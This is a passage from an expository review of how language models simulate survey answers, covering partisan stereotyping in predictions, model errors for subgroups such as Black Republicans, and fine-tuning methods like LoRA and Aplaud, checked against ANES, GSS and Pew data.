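Having the model write its answer worked better than reading its token probabilities and made the predictions much less sensitive to the order and labels of the options. Token probabilities did worse partly because the small models often produced no valid option as their first token, which Ahnert and colleagues counted as an error. With the larger models, token probabilities could come close to the other methods. Having the model state probabilities was the most reliable way to match the distribution of answers within subgroups, which agrees with Gong and colleagues' result.

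The differences are much smaller for the questions about social change, which are more like a feeling thermometer than a question about voting is. A feeling thermometer also has far more possible answers than any question in the study, so the ranking of methods might not hold for thermometers.

Reasoning before answering made little difference. It helped slightly on the social-change questions and hurt slightly on votes. For two Qwen models trained to reason at length, reasoning did not consistently improve the match to subgroups and sometimes worsened it. When Gong and colleagues asked for a justification before the percentages, the average distance from the human distribution fell by 0.003, from a typical value of about 0.09, but the error in the average answer grew slightly. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2026 Pew Research Center study in which low, medium and high reasoning settings matched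 people's answers about equally often.

One likely reason that reasoning helps less with survey attitudes than with math is that a math problem contains everything needed to solve it, while a short profile doesn't determine how someone feels about labor unions. Reasoning may help more when the prompt includes dozens of the person's other answers, because the model then has evidence to combine.

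## What the errors reveal about the model's knowledge and biases

If a model correctly predicts that the 58-year-old woman from the first section rated labor unions at 40, the match doesn't show how the model arrived at that number. It may have repeated a published figure for people like her, combined all the facts in her profile, or applied a cliché about Republicans. All three methods give correct answers for typical people on familiar questions, so overall accuracy doesn't show which one the model used. Errors on new questions and unusual people reveal more about its method.

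### Memory, inference and stereotype

Memory means that the answer, or something very close to it, was in the training text. ANES results are public, so that text may have included the average rating that Republicans give unions, or even the row of the data file with one respondent's answers.

Inference means predicting the rating from the whole profile and giving each fact roughly the weight it deserves. A model that does this should predict a warmer rating of unions for a woman with a modest income who only leans Republican than for a wealthy strong Republican.

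A model relies on a stereotype when it gives one fact about a person, usually party, far more weight than it has among real people. For a Republican woman, for example, the model then predicts the rating that a typical Republican, or a caricature of one, would give.

| Test | If the model relies on memory | If it relies on inference | If it relies on a stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question newer than the training text | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy falls a little, if the subject resembles older ones | Accuracy holds up where the parties have taken clear sides |
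| Unusual person, such as a Black Republican | Poor predictions, because few published tables cover such small groups | Race and party both affect the prediction | Same prediction as for any other Republican |
| Party removed from the profile | Depends on which published results match the remaining facts | Accuracy falls about as much as a regression's | Accuracy falls much more, or the model switches to another stereotype |

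The categories overlap, because a model that has memorized average ratings by party will behave much like a model with a stereotype. Party is the best single predictor of many ratings, so it is reasonable for a model to use it. The model errs when its predictions depend on party more than people's real ratings do.

The vote predictions described earlier provide evidence on the last test. When Yang and colleagues removed party and ideology from the profiles, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 29 points and the trained random forest's fell by 21. GPT-3.5's larger drop is consistent with it having relied too much on political labels, although the forest also had the advantage of learning from other respondents.

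### Evidence for memory

Morris and colleagues found much larger errors on new or obscure questions than on ones pollsters ask often. This would happen if the model were recalling poll results, but also if it were inferring answers, because the training text contains less discussion of obscure subjects as well as fewer poll results about them. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 barely reduced the average error, from 6.8 to 6.7 points, and giving the model live news didn't help.

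Elections provide a cleaner test because the subject is familiar but the results did not exist when the model was trained. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic survey data predicted the margin between the two parties in 14 races with a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Since no model could have memorized these results, the simulation apparently had some value without memory. But a program that repeated each state's previous result might also have come fairly close. Vote margins also differ from attitudes toward groups, and Verasight sells real surveys, the kind of data that did better in this comparison.

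Researchers can also test directly for memorized survey data. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit similar in name and approach to *Probable but Not Valid*, includes a memorization probe that ruled out one form of leakage from the training data. Memory of published averages is harder to rule out, because a model can learn an average from many articles without being able to reproduce any of them.

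Remembering survey averages can explain only part of a model's success at predicting individuals' attitudes. It would put the predictions at about the right level and might separate Democrats from Republicans. Memorization would help the model distinguish two Republican women of the same age only if it had memorized their individual records.

### How much models rely on party

Shor and colleagues, whose measure of proportionate reduction in error (PRE) appeared earlier, named their study after the three explanations. Their January 2026 draft compares model predictions with the answers of 17,673 people to 30 policy questions in the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. The abstract gives the number of models as 18, but the tables list about 30. The questions ask whether people support or oppose specific policies on abortion, the environment, guns, health care, immigration and trade. Party probably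 matters more for these answers than for thermometer ratings of scientists or the police.

The table shows some of the results. The last two columns give the median difference across the 30 policies, in percentage points, between the real and simulated shares of each party's supporters who back a policy.

| Model | Correct answers | PRE | Error for Democrats | Error for Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
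| Claude 3 Haiku | 72.1% | 0.35 | 12 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.6% | 0.33 | 12 | 25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 71.0% | 0.32 | 12 | 30 |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.5% | 0.31 | 11 | 19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.9% | 0.29 | 10 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 0.26 | 12 | 24 |

GPT-5 mini is several years newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but their accuracy differs by less than a percentage point. The PRE values probably overstate how well the models did. They imply a baseline accuracy of 57%, which seems low for questions that include popular measures such as background checks for gun buyers. The baseline may have been the single most common answer across all 30 questions, which would be easier to beat than the majority answer to each question.

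The researchers also had the models rate their confidence in each prediction. For some models, these ratings helped distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. EXAONE 3.5 32B, an open model from LG, rated its confidence as high for 40% of its predictions, and 81% of those were correct, compared with 69% overall. GPT-5 mini's ratings were less useful because it rated its confidence as high for 89% of its predictions, and 71.8% of those were correct, compared with 70.5% overall. High ratings may also just reflect easy questions, where most people agree, so it isn't clear that any model's ratings identified which people were hard to predict.

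Shor and colleagues regressed the real and simulated answers on the respondents' characteristics and compared the weights to see what the predictions depended on. The simulated answers depended heavily on party for every issue, and there was much less evidence that the models used the other characteristics accurately. This matches Bisbee and colleagues' finding that models exaggerated partisanship in thermometer ratings.

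Much of this exaggeration disappears in overall averages. GPT-3.5's estimates of the share of people supporting a policy were off by an average of 10 points for the whole sample, but by 18 for Democrats, 17 for independents and 30 for Republicans. Weighted by group size, the errors for the three groups averaged about 21 points, so combining the groups removed roughly half of the error.

Shor and colleagues also used all 30 answers to place real and simulated respondents on one left–right scale. By their measure of polarization, the simulated parties were further apart than the real ones for 26 of 27 models. The median excess was 120% for small open models and 262% for commercial ones, although the commercial models were more accurate on individual questions. Choosing the most likely answer for each person can produce both results. If 70% of Republicans support a border wall, the best guess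 for each Republican is support. A model that always makes this guess will be right 70% of the time but will produce a Republican party that agrees completely about the wall. Some of the apparent stereotyping may therefore come from asking for a single answer rather than from inaccurate information about the parties.

### Black Republicans and other rare profiles

People whose characteristics predict conflicting political attitudes are a better test of the model. About 90% of the Black partisans in this survey were Democrats, and only 121 respondents were Black Republicans. A model that relies only on party will predict the same attitudes for Black Republicans as for other Republicans.

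Shor and colleagues conclude that performance deteriorates substantially for such groups. Their figures for GPT-3.5, the only model in this comparison, are more mixed.

| Group | Respondents | Mean error in support (points) | Policies with the correct majority side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Democrats | 7,701 | 18 | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 21 | 90% |
| All Republicans | 4,804 | 30 | 80% |
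| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29 | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 27 | 50% |

GPT-3.5 identified the majority view of Black Republicans on only half of the policies, no better than chance. But its average error was slightly smaller for them than for Republicans in general. This may be because Black Republicans are more evenly divided, so a smaller error can still put the prediction on the wrong side of 50%. For example, predicting 75% support when the true figure is 48% gets the majority wrong with an error of 27 points, while predicting 85% when the true figure is 55% gets it right with an error of 30 points.

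The group's small size also adds noise. With 121 people, the standard error of a share near 50% is 4.5 points, so the survey could easily show the wrong majority on a close question. The evidence suggests that GPT-3.5 missed what is distinctive about Black Republicans, as the stereotype explanation predicts. It does not show that the model was unusually inaccurate about them, because the average error for Republicans of every kind was large.

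A model that responds to more of a profile does not necessarily predict attitudes better. *Plausible but Not Valid* changed one demographic fact at a time and kept the rest of the profile fixed. The models responded to every field they received, but the human data did not support some of these effects. A model can therefore err by ignoring race when it is related to an attitude, or by changing its prediction based on race when the two are unrelated.

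### Does the order of the facts matter?

GPT-3.5's estimates of policy support changed with the order of the facts in a profile, which suggests that it did not infer attitudes from the content alone. Shor and colleagues put the facts about 200 respondents in 100 random orders, without changing the wording, and compared the highest and lowest estimates of overall support for each policy. The gap was 10 points or more for 13 of the 30 policies. It was widest, at almost 20 points, for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life, where estimates ranged from 21% to 41%.

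These ranges sound more alarming than they should, because they compare the two most extreme results out of 100. The standard deviation between runs was about 2 points for a typical policy. Ordinary randomness could produce that much variation. If each of the 200 simulated people had a 5% chance of changing their answer between runs, the standard deviation would be:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.015

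That is 1.5 points, and the highest and lowest of 100 such runs would typically be about 8 points apart. A control that repeated the same order 100 times would show how much of the variation comes from the order.

Even without that control, order seems to have mattered for some policies. Independent random draws for each person can't produce a standard deviation above √[p(1 − p)/200], where p is the average support. Four of the 30 policies exceeded this limit, including the two abortion questions with the widest ranges. Something must have shifted many simulated people's answers in the same direction, and the order of the facts is the obvious candidate. A model with good information about these people's views would not be so sensitive to order. Newer models may be more stable than GPT-3.5.

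### Stereotypes as exaggerated real differences

A stereotype can be wrong about how much two groups differ and still be right about which group scores higher. Psychologists call this a kernel of truth. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, measured it with a formula:

predicted average for group A = (1 + γ) × real average for A − γ × real average for B

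The prediction is exact when γ (gamma) is zero and moves away from the other group when γ is positive. Suppose Republicans rate unions at 45 on average and Democrats at 65. With a γ of 0.5 for both parties, the predictions are 35 and 75. They correctly place Democrats higher, but the difference has doubled from 20 degrees to 40. In general, when both parties have the same γ, the difference grows by a factor of 1 + 2γ.

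Jeoung and colleagues used ten ANES questions about issues such as government health insurance, most of them with a seven-point scale. ANES asks respondents to place themselves and each party on the scale. The researchers asked six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 8B, to place the parties. They compared each party's placement with the average position of people who identify with that party and with where human respondents placed it. The models exaggerated the parties' positions relative to both.

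The comparison with human guesses is the more convincing of the two. A party's official program may be more extreme than the views of its average supporter, so a model could answer a question about the party well and still seem to exaggerate. But the human respondents answered the same question and exaggerated less.

The researchers explain the exaggeration by representativeness, which is how much more common a trait is in one group than in another:

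R = P(trait | group A) / P(trait | group B)

For example, about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, but fewer than 2% of people worldwide do, so R is at least 5 and people overestimate how common red hair is among the Irish. Similarly, suppose 12% of Republicans and 2% of Democrats rate unions at 0 on a feeling thermometer. That rating is six times as common among Republicans, but 88% of them give a different one. A model that treats distinctive ratings as typical would predict 0 for too many Republicans.

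Jeoung and colleagues also tried prompts that help people correct this mistake. One described the error before asking the question, another had the model revise its first answer in light of the description, and a third asked for reasons. The prompts reduced the exaggeration but did not remove it, so the exaggeration depends partly on the prompt. However, a warning against stereotypes might pull every answer toward the middle, including correct ones. To rule this out, researchers would need to include questions on which the parties really are far apart.

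### Why models both exaggerate and erase differences

The largest recent studies differ on the direction of the error. Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, compared digital twins with real survey results. They conclude in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimate public opinion poorly. Their chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

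In contrast, *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports that models made groups look too similar. The study varied how much information the models received about American survey panelists. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most of all between religions and ethnic groups. Morris and colleagues found that their simulation pulled every party's supporters toward an even split.

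*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models on questions from ten high-quality surveys in the United States and Canada, using persona prompts for groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income, and employment. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education, and values. Depending on the topic, the models exaggerated or understated the differences between groups, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. On some questions about everyday experiences, such as access to services, the models showed no difference between groups that differ in the survey data.

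A model can make both errors even if it has learned the real percentages. Suppose that it always gives the most likely answer for a person's group and that the two groups in the table are the same size.

| | Group A's support | Group B's support | Real difference | Simulated difference | Model's average error | Error of using the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 60% | 40% | 20 | 100 | 40 | 10 |
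| Policy 2 | 90% | 60% | 30 | 0 | 25 | 15 |

On policy 1, the majorities are on opposite sides, so the model predicts that everyone in group A supports it and everyone in group B opposes it. On policy 2, both majorities are in favor, so the model predicts that everyone supports it and the difference between the groups disappears. Assigning everyone their group's majority view would explain answers that look nearly universal, as in the Pew study, and errors that change direction from one topic to the next.

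Feeling thermometers can have the same problem. If the most common rating of the police is 50 among Democrats and 85 among Republicans, a model that always gives the most common rating produces a difference of 35 degrees, while the real averages might be 60 and 75, a difference of 15. Asking the model for the probability of each range of ratings, as described in the previous section, would show whether its distribution was wrong or the error came only from reporting the most common rating.

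Overreliance on party pushes the parties apart and can also make men and women within a party look identical, because the model ignores respondents' sex. Chat tuning may also discourage a model from linking attitudes to religion or ethnicity. This could help explain why *Necessary for What?* found those differences flattened, but it is a guess, because the comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning.

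### When the overall average beats the model

Ratto's most striking result is that the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group, which requires no knowledge of how the groups differ.

Some arithmetic shows what this does and doesn't imply. Take two groups of equal size with a real difference of δ (delta). Suppose the model predicts a difference of c × δ and misses the overall average by L. Its average error over the two groups is then the larger of two numbers:

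|L| and |c − 1| × δ/2

Predicting the overall average for both groups gives an error of δ/2. So the model has a smaller error only if its overall level is off by less than half the real difference and c is between 0 and 2.

Compression alone therefore can't make a model do worse than the baseline. If the model predicts half of the real difference and gets the overall level right, its error is half the baseline's. To do worse than the baseline, it has to reverse the difference, more than double it, or miss the overall level by more than half of the difference. More than doubling the difference corresponds to a γ above 0.5 in Jeoung and colleagues' formula.

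The model may do worse than the baseline mainly because its overall estimate is off. Differences between men and women or between age groups are often only a few points. If two groups differ by 6 points, a model that gets the difference exactly right still does worse than the baseline when its overall estimate is off by 4, because the baseline takes the overall average from the survey. A model can therefore do worse than the baseline even if it captures some real differences between groups. This is still a serious failure for anyone who wants to use the model in place of a survey, because they would have no overall average to correct it with.

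The models rarely identified which groups differ most. This is stronger evidence of missing knowledge than an error in the overall level, which shifts all groups equally and leaves their differences unchanged.

Li, Li and Qiu (2025) tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 on ANES questions about abortion and unauthorized immigration. They found that accuracy at one level of grouping did not carry over to others, so a model could be accurate about a broad group but inaccurate about the smaller groups within it. Among real people, support in a group is the average of support in its subgroups, weighted by their size. If 70% of Democratic women and 30% of Republican women support a policy, and the two groups are the same size, then 50% of these women support it. Nothing forces a model to follow this arithmetic when it answers separately about "women" and "Republican women". The models also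 underrepresented minority opinions, as one would expect if they mostly gave the most likely answer.

### Which groups have the largest errors

In the Pew study, the twins were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. In Shor and colleagues' data, every model had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. Ratto found lower accuracy for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were also less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes. FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes Verasight's first comparison, in which the error averaged about 8 points for major demographic groups and was up to 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Donald Trump.

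The models may well have a liberal or a white, middle-class bias. Training text probably contains more writing by educated people than by others, and chat tuning may make a model less likely to express some conservative views. Such a bias could explain this pattern of errors, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

Some of the apparent error may be noise from small groups, which may also have affected Simmons and Savinov's test. If a survey has only 30 members of a group, even a flawless model would appear to be wrong by about 7 points on average. This noise could explain part, but not most, of the 30-point errors that Verasight reported for the smallest groups.

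Errors also differ between groups because some groups are more one-sided than others. If 85% of Black respondents disapprove of a president, a model that gives the most likely answer for each person predicts 100% and misses by 15 points. A model that hedges toward an even split and predicts 60% misses by 25. Hedging causes much less error for an evenly divided group. This may explain why Morris and colleagues' simulation, which hedged, had a larger error for Democrats (13.8 points) than for Republicans (11.7) or independents (10.4). The larger error for Republicans is therefore common but not universal.

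Members of a group can also differ in ways that the profile doesn't capture. Republicans include libertarians, religious conservatives and people who mainly dislike Democrats, and they may disagree with one another about trade more than Democrats do. A researcher could check this by fitting a regression on the same profiles. If the regression also does worse for Republicans, the problem lies partly in the profile.

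Few-shot examples do not automatically correct these inequalities. In Simmons and Savinov's test, the examples mainly helped predictions for white groups.

### A model trained on partisan tweets

The training text was unknown in the studies discussed so far, but Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) controlled part of it in *CommunityLM*. They continued training one copy of GPT-2, a small base model that OpenAI released in 2019, on about 4.8 million tweets by Democrats, and a second copy on the same number of tweets by Republicans.

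A user counted as a Democrat if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as a Republican if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. The tweets ended on April 10, 2020, the day ANES began a survey of 3,080 adults with 30 feeling thermometers, so neither copy of the model could have memorized the results.

The researchers had each copy complete a phrase such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times instead of asking it for a rating. A separate program classified the tone of each completion as negative, neutral or positive, and the researchers used the average tone as the party's attitude. They then checked whether the party with the more positive completions was also the one whose supporters rated the target more warmly in the survey. Democrats were warmer toward 21 of the 30 targets, so always answering "Democrats" would be right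 70% of the time.

| Method (best prompt or search for each) | Targets with the correct warmer party |
|---|---|
| Party whose tweets mention the target more often | 53.3% |
| Always "Democrats" | 70.0% |
| Original GPT-2, told to speak as a Democrat or Republican | 77.3% |
| GPT-3 Curie, told the same | 93.3% |
| Tone of real tweets that contain the target's name | 93.3% |
| GPT-2 trained on each party's tweets | 97.3% |

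The trained models predicted about 29 of the 30 targets correctly. The two copies differed only in the tweets they were trained on, so the tweets must have caused the difference in their predictions. This is the clearest evidence in the section that training text can produce partisan predictions.

It is less clear what the trained models had learned. Finding real tweets about a target and measuring their tone gave the right answer for 28 of the 30, one fewer than the trained models. Jiang and colleagues also found that 65% of the Republican model's completions and 70% of the Democratic model's already existed in the training tweets. Most of the output therefore repeated those tweets, even though the models had never seen the survey. The researchers point out that a model, unlike a keyword search, can connect different names for the same person, but this advantage was small for these targets.

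Accuracy fell to 84.7% when the prompt was only the target's name, largely because many completions were too short to have a clear tone.

The study also shows that training text can exaggerate the differences between parties. Anthony Fauci was then the most prominent government scientist in the pandemic. When the models completed "Dr. Fauci is a", the Republican model's most likely next word was "liar" and the Democratic model's was "hero". In the survey, however, the two parties' average ratings of Fauci were only 8.4 degrees apart. People who tweet about politics and follow politicians from only one party are not typical of their party's supporters, so a model that accurately reproduced their tone would still give a wrong estimate of the average Republican's views. Both models also ranked Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate, highly, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the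 kind of people who use Twitter.

Identifying the warmer party is much easier than predicting a rating. The models could score 97% without any information about how warm either party was or how two Republicans differed. The tone of a completion also doesn't convert directly into degrees on the thermometer. Even if most tweets about a target are negative, most people might have no strong feelings about it, never tweet about it, and rate it 50.

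### What a cold prediction does not show

If a model predicts that a Republican would rate the Democratic Party at 10, the 10 is an estimate of that person's feelings, not evidence of the model's own view of the party. This is still true when the prediction is lower than the person's actual rating, though it is easier to forget then.

The same prediction error can have different causes, and its size doesn't show which one is responsible. Suppose the average Republican with a certain profile rates unions at 45 degrees and a model predicts 20. The training text may contain more angry Republicans than moderate ones, as the tweets did. Chat tuning may have changed how strongly the model responds to a political label. The prompt may also be at fault, since asking the model to imagine "a Republican" invites a typical example, and asking for a single number hides the model's uncertainty.

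Researchers have to change one thing at a time to separate these causes. Rewording the prompt or asking for probabilities is easy and shows how much of the error depends on the question. Comparing a base model with its chat-tuned version helps isolate the effect of tuning, but the two usually need different prompts, which could also explain a difference in their errors. Testing the effect of training text requires training models, as Jiang and colleagues did, and few researchers can train a large one. Ratto found that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. Large models probably share much of their training text, so this suggests that developers' choices in later training also affect the errors.

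If a model's answers resemble those of a group, such as young urban Democrats, that is weak evidence that the model is biased toward the group's views. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that they could predict which groups a model would resemble from how varied each group's answers were, whatever text the model had been trained on.

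## Training on survey data and correcting predictions with human answers

With three Democrats and three Republicans in a few-shot prompt, the estimated difference between the parties' ratings had a standard error of about 20 degrees. The standard error would fall to about 0.6 degrees with 3,000 people from each party. Large surveys have that many respondents, and fine-tuning lets a language model learn from all of them. Researchers can also use human answers to correct predictions without training the model. They can interview a small sample, measure the average difference between the predictions and the actual answers, and adjust the overall estimate by that amount.

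### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely each token is. Examples in a prompt leave the weights unchanged and affect only the requests that include them. In fine-tuning, the training software gives the model a profile and a question, checks what probability the model assigns to the person's real answer, and calculates which small changes to the weights would raise it. If the 58-year-old woman rated unions at 40 and the model gave 40 a probability of 0.10, the log-loss is 2.3. One small change to the weights might raise the probability to 0.12 and lower the loss to 2.1. The software repeats this for thousands of answers.

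Changing every weight is expensive, so most researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It keeps each original table of weights, W₀, and trains two thin tables whose product it adds:

W = W₀ + AB

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If A has 64 columns and B has 64 rows, together they hold 524,288, about 3% as many.

A fine-tuned model, like a regression, has learned from other people's answers, so trained baselines no longer have an unfair advantage over it. It should beat a regression or a random forest trained on the same people.

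### Combining question, respondent and year

Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, trained a model on the answers of 68,846 GSS respondents to 3,699 questions from 1972 to 2021. They reduced every answer to one of two sides, such as agree or disagree. Their model represents the question, the respondent and the year by 50 numbers each:

- **Question.** Alpaca 7B, a small open language model, reads the question, and a trainable layer compresses the result to 50 numbers.
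- **Respondent.** The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them until they fit the person's known answers. People who answer alike end up with similar numbers.
- **Year.** These numbers also start out random. They allow the same question to get different answers in 1990 and 2010.

The model joins the three lists into one list of 150 numbers, x₀, and passes it through layers that multiply its parts together:

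xₗ₊₁ = x₀ ⊙ (Wₗxₗ + bₗ) + xₗ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. This lets the model learn how factors combine, for example that conservatism affects views of a vaccine mandate more during a pandemic. Further layers turn the result into a probability of agreement.

Alpaca's weights stay fixed, so this is training on top of a language model and not fine-tuning in the strict sense. When Kim and Lee also updated those weights with LoRA, accuracy barely changed.

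Kim and Lee tested the model on three kinds of gap in the data. They report the AUC on a scale from 0 to 1, so guessing scores 0.5 instead of 50. The matrix factorization baseline also learns a list of numbers for each person and question, but doesn't use the question's text. The last column gives the share of predicted population percentages that fell within 5 points of the real ones.

| What is missing | AUC, Kim and Lee's model | AUC, matrix factorization | Within 5 points |
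|---|---|---|---|
| Some people's answers | 0.868 | 0.856 | 91.9% |
| Everyone's answers in one year | 0.862 | 0.807 | 73.6% |
| Everyone's answers in every year | 0.701 | not possible | 17.5% |

For scattered missing answers, the language model added almost nothing over matrix factorization, which had slightly more exact matches (78.4% against 78.3%). The language model helped more when a whole year was missing. Other tables in the paper give lower scores for that task, 0.83 and 0.73, which makes the gap between the two methods nearly twice as wide. Only a language model could predict answers to questions it had never seen answered, but it did so poorly, with two-thirds of the predicted percentages more than 10 points off.

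The AUC also overstates how well the model distinguishes people. It compares a random "yes" with a random "no" from all the questions pooled. The two usually come from different questions, so a model can score well just by learning which statements most people agree with. When Kim and Lee shuffled the respondents' numbers, so that each person had somebody else's, the AUC for missing years fell from 0.857 to 0.720. About 60% of the improvement over guessing therefore didn't depend on who was answering.

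Polls by other organizations provide an outside check on the model's estimates. In years when another poll had asked a question but the GSS had not, the model's percentages differed from the poll's by 12.0 points on average. Real GSS results differed from other polls in the same year by almost as much, 11.2 points. For same-sex marriage, which the GSS asked about in this form only from 2006, the model's estimates closely followed the rise in support that other polls recorded from 1992.

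Fitting a separate trend line to each question's past results is much simpler and often does as well as the model, with an average error of about 3 points against the model's 3.8. The model's advantage is that it can also make predictions for questions with only one other year of data, which is too little to fit a trend line. Its average error on those questions was 5.1 points.

Kim and Lee's model did worse than guessing when it predicted whether people approve of the president's performance, with an AUC of 0.44. This is probably because the president's party changes, so people who approved in the training years may disapprove in the year being predicted. A model trained on ratings of one party's leaders could make the same mistake with the other party's. Kim and Lee's model also predicts only which side of a question a person takes, so for a thermometer it could estimate the chance that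 a rating is above 50 but not whether the rating is 60 or 95.

### Which groups the trained model predicts worst

The model was less accurate for racial minorities, people with less education or income, and independents. The table shows the AUC for scattered missing answers.

| Group | Kim and Lee's model | Matrix factorization |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.872 | 0.860 |
| Black | 0.854 | 0.843 |
| Other races | 0.849 | 0.838 |
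| No high school diploma | 0.853 | 0.839 |
| Graduate degree | 0.888 | 0.876 |
| Lowest fifth of incomes | 0.855 | 0.842 |
| Highest fifth of incomes | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| Independents | 0.860 | 0.849 |
| Strong Republicans | 0.876 | 0.863 |

These gaps are much smaller than those in the Pew and Verasight tests of prompted models, although the measures differ. Matrix factorization has almost the same gaps, and biased training text can't explain them because the method reads no text. Kim and Lee think the better-predicted groups hold more consistent opinions, so that one answer reveals more about the next. Another possible explanation is that the GSS has fewer Black respondents to learn from, about 14% of the sample. The data do not separate the two explanations.

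### Comparison with prompted models

Kim and Lee compared their model with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2018 GSS data. Every prompt included 15 facts about the person, such as party and ideology. Some also included ten of the person's other answers, chosen either at random or because they correlated most strongly with the target question.

| Predictor | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Kim and Lee's model, some people's answers missing | 78.7% |
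| Kim and Lee's model, whole year missing | 72.3% |
| Kim and Lee's model, question never asked | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o, profile only | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o, ten random answers | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o, ten most correlated answers | 70.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, profile only | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ten random answers | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ten most correlated answers | 70.1% |

Ten random answers barely helped the prompted models, while ten well-chosen ones added 5 to 6 points, consistent with the earlier evidence on same-person context.

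The first row is not a fair comparison, because the trained model had learned from other people's answers to the same question in the same year. For a question nobody has asked, the trained model's accuracy was 67.2%. The best prompts reached 70%, but they used answers selected by correlation, which can't be done for a new question. Prompts with randomly selected answers could be used, and they were about 2 to 3 points less accurate than the trained model, which had the advantage of all the person's other answers instead of ten.

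### Adapting a model to one person

Kim and Lee adapt their model to each person through 50 numbers outside the language model. One could instead change the language model's weights for each person, but a respondent may have answered only 20 to 40 questions, far too few to reliably learn the many numbers in a full LoRA adapter. *Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains one adapter on everybody and then a small correction for each person.

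They first split the shared adapter into three parts, AB = UΣVᵀ. V picks out 64 patterns in the signals inside the model, Σ sets the strength of each, and U determines each pattern's effect. Everyone shares U and V. Each person u gets a 64-by-64 table, C, that strengthens, weakens or mixes the patterns, and a pair of lists, α and β, for habits that the shared patterns miss:

Wᵤ = W₀ + s·U(Σ + Cᵤ)Vᵀ + αᵤβᵤᵀ

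Here s is a fixed scaling factor. A person's table has 4,096 numbers, compared with 524,288 for a separate adapter of the same rank. Including the extra lists, Aplaud stores about 2% as much per person as a separate adapter would. Training takes one or two minutes per person on a powerful graphics processor, so training for 2,000 respondents would take 33 to 67 hours.

The researchers tested the method on four Pew surveys and the GSS. The table shows exact matches for Mistral 7B, a small open model, and for GPT-5. GPT-5 received either a profile alone or a profile with the five most relevant of the person's earlier answers. The last row shows a more compressed version of Aplaud that usually did best.

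| | Gender and leadership | Trust in science | Family | Economic inequality | GSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, profile | 53.9% | 61.7% | 49.5% | 45.7% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5, five earlier answers | 63.8% | 70.0% | 61.7% | 52.1% | 51.1% |
| Mistral, shared adapter | 65.5% | 70.7% | 56.8% | 47.1% | 43.4% |
| Mistral, separate adapter per person | 67.3% | 78.5% | 63.7% | 49.3% | 43.2% |
| Mistral, Aplaud+ | 68.8% | 78.6% | 65.4% | 49.9% | 46.1% |

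The personal correction added between 3 and 9 points to the shared adapter's score. A seven-billion-parameter model also beat GPT-5 on three of the five surveys, though GPT-5 had not been trained on them. GPT-5 did better on the other two when given just five earlier answers. The highest GSS score, 56.5%, came from AdaLoRA, which trains a shared adapter differently and uses no personal correction, so the training method mattered more than personalization on that survey. The main comparison leaves out majority-answer and random-forest baselines, so it is hard to judge whether 69% on gender and leadership is good.

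### Demographic patterns or individual habits

When training on survey answers improves a model's predictions, the model may have learned how groups differ or just how particular people in the data tend to answer. To distinguish these possibilities, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings in which 2,614 people judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. The model received the text alone, with the rater's age, gender, race and education, with an arbitrary rater ID, or with both the demographics and the ID.

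Demographics somewhat improved predictions of how raters in the training data would rate new texts. The rater's ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. For people absent from the training data, the ID number was useless, as expected, but demographics didn't help either. The model had apparently learned almost nothing about how ratings differ by age or gender.

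Demographics had helped with known raters mainly when a rater's combination of traits was unique. If the data contain only one Hispanic man in his seventies with a graduate degree, that description works as an ID number, and the model can link his personal habits to it.

This result probably doesn't carry over fully to thermometers. The profiles didn't include party or ideology, and ratings of a political party depend on party identification far more than ratings of an email's politeness depend on age. Even a simple regression can learn that link and apply it to new people. But the study shows why the choice of test data matters. If the same respondents appear in the training and test data, the model may be accurate because it learned their individual habits, and it could do much worse on someone whose answers weren't in the training data. Kim and Lee's model can't make a personal prediction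 for such a person, because that person's 50 numbers would still be random.

### Correcting an average with a small sample

Suppose a researcher wants the average rating of unions in a large population and has a profile for everyone. The model's predictions average 62, but the model may be biased. The researcher interviews 100 randomly chosen people, who rate unions 5 points below their own predictions on average. The corrected estimate is 62 − 5 = 57. In general:

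estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (answer − prediction) among the people interviewed

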